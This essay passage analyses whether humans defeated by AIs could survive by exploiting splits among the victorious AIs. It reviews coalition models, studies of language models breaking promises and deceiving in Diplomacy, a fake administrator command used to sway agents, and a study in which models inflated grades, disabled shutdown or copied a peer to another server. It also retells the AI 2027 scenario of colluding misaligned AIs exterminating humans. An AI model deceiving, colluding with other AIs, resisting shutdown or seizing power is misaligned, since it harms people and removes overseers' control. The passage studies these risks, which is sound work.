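Guarding against such plots is harder than guarding against a single traitor. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes a procedure in which AI agents look several steps ahead before they join or leave a group. It gives a minimum probability that no agent would gain by moving alone. This minimum falls with each agent added, because any of them might reason badly. If each agent has a 2 percent chance of error and looking ahead has a further 5 percent chance of missing something important, the minimum is 91 percent for two agents and 75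 percent for ten. The procedure doesn't try to prevent several agents from leaving together, because that is computationally harder.

Rival AIs might also lie to each other. According to *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), earlier studies found that models that reason before answering are often better at deceiving than at detecting deception. If that remained true of much more capable AIs, more talk between them could lead to more successful betrayals. The AIs Ruthenis describes would avoid this problem by inspecting each other's code. If they couldn't do that, they would have to judge each other by words and past conduct, as human allies do.

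### What happens when language models play

Researchers have begun to study how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave in games with several players, but the evidence is thin. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) notes that most earlier work covered two-player games, and that groups of two or three are too small to show how coalitions form.

The board game Diplomacy comes closer. Seven European powers negotiate, often in private, then all move at once, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tracked the promises of four AI models over eight games each, using another model as the judge. The four models broke between 35 and 51 percent of their promises overall. They broke 60 to 78 percent of promises to join an attack or support another player's units, but only 10 to 30 percent of promises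 to stay neutral. The judge counted failures to act as broken promises, so some of the broken promises may have been mistakes.

If AIs behaved similarly after a takeover, their alliances would not be very reliable. But a promise to fight beside humans would be unreliable too, since the models broke that kind of promise most often, and they usually kept the kind that a promise to leave humans alone would be.

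Strong players did not generally seek the support of weak ones. As they gained territory, most models came to regard every other power as an enemy, with Claude Opus 4 the only exception. Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, was aggressive towards weak opponents and markedly restrained towards strong ones, the opposite of what a defeated party would want.

OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with the others even as its army grew, and exchanging messages seems to have held it back. When Duffy and colleagues banned all messages, it scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2. With messages allowed, its lead was 0.65 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers suggest that good relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, communication can discourage betrayal as well as make it easier.

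They also tested something close to a defeated party's problem. They made every other power consider Turkey an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to win them over in one phase of negotiation. They ran 20 trials of each of six methods. An attempt counted as a success if another power came to describe Turkey as something better than an enemy, whether or not it helped Turkey. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy hardly ever worked. Sincere apologies and lies did better, with lies succeeding in 11 percent of attempts. A fake administrator's command to obey Turkey succeeded in 31 percent and shifted attitudes much further. One small model played all the other powers, and a more capable one might not have been fooled by the fake command.

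In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), seven AI models play a game under anonymous names. They talk in pairs, make speeches and vote out one player in each of five rounds. The five losers still have real power, because they choose the winner from the two finalists. A player that makes too many enemies on the way to the final can therefore lose there. In the one game that Murphy quotes, both finalists asked the losers to reward their honesty and consistency. The winner had admitted to two of the losers that it had voted against them.

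Over 999 games with 49 models, eliminated players were 8.3 percentage points more likely than other voters to support a finalist from their own company. The figure was 15.7 points for OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's showed no clear preference. Since the names were anonymous, the voters may have found arguments in a familiar style more convincing. This is some evidence that similar AIs would agree more easily with each other, though a preference of this size would leave many votes to compete for.

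Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tried to lure agents away from groups that had already formed. The agents did not leave on their own to join a richer group, even when moving carried no penalty. But many of the weaker models accepted when the richer group invited them. This suggests that a faction would have to approach recruits openly, which is risky if the recruits' partners are watching.

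All these games differ from a world after a takeover in ways that favour the weak. The rules guarantee losers a vote, or let every player send messages on equal terms, whereas Ruthenis mainly argues that the strong would talk far more often than the weak. The players can't inspect each other's code or build a successor. They also have little at stake, and Murphy warns that models might behave differently if they were rewarded for winning. The weak players were other models, so the games can't show how AIs would treat humans.

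### Whether models prefer other AIs to humans

If AIs generally preferred other AIs to humans, they would be more likely to settle without humans. Researchers have found several such preferences, but they are uneven and conflicting.

Models clearly favour text that other models have written. In 2025 Laurito and colleagues had five models choose between human and AI descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. For products, the models chose the AI version more often than human judges did, by 26 to 59 percentage points. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the results and detected no preference among models for their own writing over that of other models. The estimated difference was about 2 percentage points, within the range of chance, and the design would almost certainly have detected a difference of 10. A shared preference for model-written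 text could help AIs from rival companies persuade one another, though choosing a product description is very different from joining a conspiracy.

Models' trust in humans is less consistent. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), eight models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when they were shown how both had performed and had to bet on one, they chose the algorithm disproportionately often, even when it had done worse. A model's stated trust in humans may therefore be a poor guide to whether it would back them.

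In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested whether 12 models would abandon their own answer when seven other participants all gave the same wrong one. They used nine kinds of task and varied who the participants were said to be.

| Who gave the wrong answer | How often the models adopted it |
|---|---|
| Participants with no label | 13.3% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
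| Models of the same family | 16.4% |
| Models of another family | 6.9% |

The models followed other AIs more readily than unlabelled participants, but they did not follow humans significantly less than unlabelled participants. They were much warier of models from another company. This is mildly encouraging for humans hoping to divide AIs, because the strongest rivals after a takeover might well come from different companies.

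A single participant giving the right answer did not help much. When the wrong majority came from a model's own group and the correct participant from the other, the model followed the majority even more often, in 21.4 percent of cases on average. An outsider who exposes an AI's partners might therefore strengthen its loyalty to them, although this effect was smallest when the outsider was human. Most of these differences disappeared when Soffer and colleagues told the models to reason step by step before answering, as capable AIs would presumably do before an important decision.

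Models will also sometimes protect another AI by disobeying instructions. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* gave eight models ordinary tasks that would lead to another model being shut down. All eight sometimes acted to prevent this, for example by inflating the other model's grades, disabling the shutdown or copying the model to another server. Some did so in up to 99 percent of trials, and they protected cooperative partners more than uncooperative ones. The researchers told Fortune (2026) that the cause might be a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". The first explanation now looks more likely, because in a later replication, four models protected a human employee from losing their job about as much as they protected an AI from being shut down.

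Experience may matter more than any built-in preference. Chen placed agents in groups with meaningless names and let them share out points for ten rounds. When agents had to give something up to share points, the group's name alone made a difference of only about 2 points out of 10. In 11 of 15 OpenAI models, seeing group members favour each other added 3.5 to 8 points. When Chen invented a history in which an agent's own group had favoured the other side, the agent also favoured the other side.

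Three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, split their points almost equally between the groups. But GPT-6 Astra took sides strongly when Chen gave it an invented history of two hostile groups. After a takeover, AIs would have a real history of that kind, because they would have worked together against humans.

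## Whether a split would come too late

AIs that took over together might well fall out, as many victorious coalitions have, but perhaps only after humans had nothing left to offer. The Poles could wait more than a century because the armies of 1914 still needed soldiers, but AIs might stop needing people much sooner. A defeated party's prospects therefore depend on whether the victors fall out while it still has something they need.

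### When the victors keep growing

The earlier four-party examples held everyone's strength fixed. Suppose instead that A, B and C start with 130, 80 and 60 units and double each period, while the defeated D stays at 30.

| Doublings | A | B | C | D | A and D against B and C | C and D against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 80 | 60 | 30 | 160 to 140 | 90 to 80 |
| 1 | 260 | 160 | 120 | 30 | 290 to 280 | 150 to 160 |
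| 2 | 520 | 320 | 240 | 30 | 550 to 560 | 270 to 320 |

In Niou and Ordeshook's model, D is essential as long as A and D together outweigh B and C. They still do after one doubling. After two, B and C together have a majority, so D is no longer essential and the victors can divide its 30 units among themselves.

In the model of Acemoglu and his colleagues, D is safe only while C needs it for protection against B, which requires C and D together to outweigh B. After one doubling, they no longer outweigh B. A, B and C then form the only lasting majority and expel D.

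D loses its position even though it keeps all its units, because the gaps it has to fill double when the victors do. If growth is smooth, D's 30 units become too few after about 1.6 doublings in the first model and 0.6 in the second.

A stronger loser gains little extra time. With 60 units instead of 30, D would stay essential for one more doubling in either model. If the victors have a 20 percent chance of falling out in each period, the chance that they fall out while D is still essential rises only from 30 to 44 percent.

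Foresight can hurt D even earlier. B, C and D could expel A at the start, but within one period B would outgrow C and D combined and could expel them both. A, B and C grow at the same rate, so C would stay safe with A and B indefinitely. A far-sighted C would therefore turn D down unless it expected D to grow too.

Growth is less dangerous to D if it doesn't widen the gaps between A, B and C. If each gained 40 units instead of doubling, they would have 170, 120 and 100. D would no longer be essential in the first model, but C and D together would still outweigh B, so D would keep its protection in the second. But small differences in growth rates widen gaps quickly. If two AI factions start with 100 units each, and one doubles every four months and the other every five, the gap between them exceeds 30 within five months.

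### How fast AIs might outgrow people

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete at a given success rate, such as 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the strength of AI factions doubled that fast, D would stop being essential in less than six months and would lose C's protection in about two.

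But task length does not measure power. An AI that can finish a two-day project is not necessarily twice as useful as one that can finish a one-day project, and nobody can run a power station or win a war with software alone. Factories, robots and weapons take time to build. If strength depended on industry that doubled every year, D would have about 19 months in the first model and seven in the second. A trend in the best AIs' abilities also doesn't show the gap between the rivals, which matters most to D.

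Progress also varies between kinds of work, and the tasks behind the trend are mostly in software. In January 2026, METR (2026) noted that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. An older model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

The trend seems fairly solid. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The task lengths were much less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

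Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI does at work. Extrapolating METR's trend gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, at an 80 percent success rate. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's estimate from its internal work, which would make that estimate about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the trend from June to October. The two measures may not be directly comparable, because workplace requests are messier than test questions and some may be impossible. But work after a takeover would be messy too, so people might remain useful for longer than the benchmark trend suggests.

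Progress could also speed up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research without being held back by a shortage of computing power. He now considers a self-reinforcing acceleration more likely. He still thinks it is far from inevitable, because such a shortage could come later. In an essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander expects any struggle between human and AI factions to fit into three or four years, after which AIs would be too far ahead for human factions to matter.

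### What humans would still hold

Conquerors have often spared the people they defeated because survivors paid taxes, grew food and served in armies. AIs might have no such reason to spare humans once machines could do all the work. They might also feel less sympathy for humans than conquerors have felt for the people they defeated, because their goals could differ from ours more than the goals of any two human societies differ.

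Bales uses the term "Goldilocks zone" for the limited range of abilities in which powerful AIs would still need or fear people. If AI abilities improve gradually, AIs should pass through this zone, though they might leave it quickly. Bales adds that abilities could be uneven, so AIs able to seize power might still depend on people for other things. The coffee example suggests that physical work could be one of these.

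The table sets out what humans might still have to offer. The speeds are rough guesses.

| Asset | Use to an AI faction | What would end its value | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Repairs, mining and construction | Enough capable robots | Years |
| Infrastructure | Electricity, chips and transport | Seizure, or newer AI-built plants | At once if AIs already run it |
| Legal title | A claim that other AIs might respect | AIs ignoring human claims | At once, unless AIs share a law that covers humans |
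| Knowledge | Secrets about places, people and machines | Telling the secret | As soon as humans share it |
| Weapons | Extra force against a rival | Disarmament or better weapons | Weeks to years |
| Capacity to disrupt | Damage to a rival's supplies | Guards, repairs and backups | Months to years |

Labour would probably be the most useful at first. Even a small economy that could maintain its own robots would need mines, power stations, transport and many other machines. But AIs could rely on existing chips and scrap for years while they built these. They might also force people to work, as the three empires conscripted Poles, which would leave workers little to bargain with. Humans would have more leverage in work that is hard to supervise, because a reluctant worker can do it badly without anyone noticing. They would lose much of this advantage if AIs could watch every worker constantly.

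AIs have already learned most of what people have published, so the only knowledge humans could bargain with is secrets, such as where a faction's rival keeps a hidden data centre. Once humans told a faction the secret, it would have no further need to give them anything in return.

Victors usually take weapons away early, as the Allies did in Germany and Japan. A few people might still be able to cut power lines or poison a water supply long afterwards. A faction would find this useful only if they could aim the damage at its rival. If both factions used the same power grid, both would have reason to remove the people who threatened it.

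The timing also depends on what the AIs quarrel about. Chips and electricity would be scarce from the start, and a faction that needed more of them immediately might value human technicians. Land and raw materials might not run short until robots had filled the empty parts of the planet, and by then robots could probably do the technicians' work as well.

### The settlement in *AI 2027* and Buterin's reply

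In the darker of the two imagined endings of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), rival AIs settle before humans can choose between them. The leading American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, help their governments negotiate an apparent peace agreement, but the real deal is between the AIs. A new system called Consensus-1 then pursues both AIs' goals, much like the joint successor that Ruthenis describes.

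For about three months Consensus-1 builds factories and solar panels around the places where people live. By mid-2030 people are in the way, so Consensus-1 infects most of them with biological weapons that spread unnoticed, then triggers the weapons with a chemical spray. Drones hunt down the survivors. Consensus-1 has no rival left that could help them.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in July 2025 that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. Kokotajlo reposted the objection and answered it in the comments.

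Buterin thinks that a world able to cure ageing by 2029 could also protect itself against engineered diseases. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of four, instant warnings to infected people by three and stronger immune defences by one and a half. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles from spreading. Imperfect defences could be enough, because an AI in a strong position might not risk an attack that was likely to fail in part.

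This requires that local authorities outside Consensus-1's control run physical security, that Consensus-1 cannot hack all their defences at once, and that it does not persuade people they need no defences. To guard against such persuasion, Buterin wants people to have AI assistants that run on their own devices and are loyal only to them.

Defences of this kind would keep people alive but might not give them influence. A city with clean air and secure computers might survive an attack, but a rival AI would gain little from allying with it unless the city could also send help. Still, a defeated party needs time to wait for its victors to split, and defences could provide that time as long as more than one AI remained.

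Kokotajlo agreed that real events would probably be messier than the scenario and that slower AI progress would leave more room for defence. But he expected power to be too concentrated by then. The leading companies and their AIs would have bought up, joined or crushed their competitors, leaving no trustworthy rival AI to build the defences. The misaligned AIs could show off some defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop them. A country that survived the first attack would also still have to win the war. France, for example, might have a power grid that no AI could hack but still face an army of robots and drones built by both the American and Chinese economies.

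Davidson doubted that AIs could neglect defence so easily, because a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising ideas, ask human experts separately for theirs, and become suspicious if the AI missed a good one. Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could already list reforms that OpenAI should make to prevent a concentration of power, but that OpenAI's failure to make them did not convince enough people that anything was wrong. After Lukas Finnveden objected, Kokotajlo accepted that the AIs would have a harder time if everyone at the company distrusted them.

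They also disagreed about how far a friendly AI could fall behind the leader without losing. Kokotajlo feared that an AI six months behind would lose, and would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader. Davidson thought six months would matter little, because new physical infrastructure takes years to build. A six-month lead makes the leader about 3.2 times as strong as its rival if strength doubles every 3.6 months, but only about 1.4 times as strong if it doubles once a year. With the slower doubling, the rival might still defend people or need their help.

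### A place under the AIs' laws

Humans might not need leverage if AIs kept a legal system that protected everyone. In his essay, which predates *AI 2027*, Alexander imagines many AIs with different goals that find it useful to preserve something like today's markets and government. They grow rich and pursue their goals legally. Humans end up like Native Americans in the United States today, who lost a conflict and have little power but have the same legal protections as everyone else and partly govern themselves. Kokotajlo gave this kind of outcome only about a 5 percent chance.

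Alexander suggests three reasons why Native Americans still have some land and rights. Some Europeans had moral objections to killing them or taking everything. Taking the last of their land by force would be more trouble than it was worth. And if the government stripped one minority of its rights, others would fear they were next.

Misaligned AIs may or may not have moral objections to taking everything from humans. Humans' capacity to do damage would protect them for a while, but it would shrink as AIs pulled ahead. Alexander is unsure whether AIs would hold back for fear of being next, because they might find humans so different from themselves that they could dispossess them without worrying that other AIs would do the same to them.

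This protection need not weaken as fast as human strength does. In the growth example, D's share of the total falls from 10 percent to less than 3 percent after two doublings, so the victors have less to gain by robbing it. Suppose taking all human property would make each AI 1 percent richer, but breaking the law would set a precedent for robbing other owners. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would expect to lose from the seizure if the precedent raised its own chance of losing everything by more than about one percentage point.

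Humans would be better off if the AIs were numerous and varied. Alexander expects perhaps three to ten companies to build the most powerful models. If every copy of a company's model shared the same goals, the copies might form a faction that works like a single organism, with no internal need for markets, courts or minority rights. These factions would then make treaties with one another, which would leave humans at a disadvantage. More varied AIs might need shared laws, but Kokotajlo was not very enthusiastic about deliberately making them more varied, because the benefit depends on a long chain of assumptions.

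The comparison with Native Americans is also less comforting across their whole history. Congress used the law to remove most southern nations from their land in the 1830s, and the stronger protections came much later. People living through a similar period under AIs might not survive to benefit from a fairer law.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a 2026 scenario from AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*), puts humans in a better position because the AIs quarrel before humans lose power. Two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, have gained influence over many governments and their weapons, but they put their chance of taking over at only 10 percent. They approach Elara-3, an aligned AI that works for the United States, and the three divide space. Deep-2 gets half, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 manages the other quarter for the United States and its allies.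 Humans also keep Earth, which the misaligned AIs hardly want.

The humans in this story do well because one of the negotiators is on their side and the United States has far more computing power than its opponents. They are not the swing partner. Governments that relied on Agent-4 or Deep-2 do much worse. Their AIs never tell them about the agreement to divide space, and China's Communist Party and other authoritarian governments later lose power.

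In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, all three AIs help design a new Consensus-1 to enforce their agreement. A comment on the LessWrong version argues that human property could therefore keep its meaning. Consensus-1 would hold the misaligned AIs to their shares, while people and companies kept trading within the human share. A robotic police force would punish anyone who took someone else's property.

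### Arrangements that might outlast human power

An arrangement made before a takeover could survive it only if something other than humans enforced it. Ordinary laws and promises in deals offered to AIs are therefore unlikely to survive, unless some AI would lose by breaking them. Consensus-1 meets this condition in the scenario because Agent-4 and Deep-2 also need it to guarantee their own shares. If they could build an enforcer that protected only AIs, humans would lose their place in the agreement.

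Humans could also try to keep power divided while they still controlled it. Finnveden suggests that a government might buy military AI from several companies, so that different systems would run different units. This would make it harder for the AIs to seize everything together, and a later quarrel would be more likely to involve forces of similar strength. Finnveden worries that all the systems could still turn out misaligned and cooperate. Kokotajlo doubts that the United States would choose this arrangement in the *AI 2027* scenario, because it would slow the race with China and leaders would already trust their main AI.

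Alexander sees a similar danger in the history of Native nations. Leaders who were losing a war sometimes invited in a European power, and their opponents then had to seek help from another. Everyone could see where this led, but they could not coordinate to stop it. The United States and China might similarly each hand more control to AIs for fear of falling behind. Humans could then lose power through their own rivalry before the AIs had any reason to quarrel with one another.

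Technical safeguards also need an early start. The AI Futures Project notes that its agreement works only because people had already invested in ways to verify what computers are doing. Even so, making enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes nearly a year, and for the first few months governments have to shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power. If AI strength doubled every 3.6 months, it would double more than three times in a year, so governments would have to start making these chips well before they knew whether they would need them.
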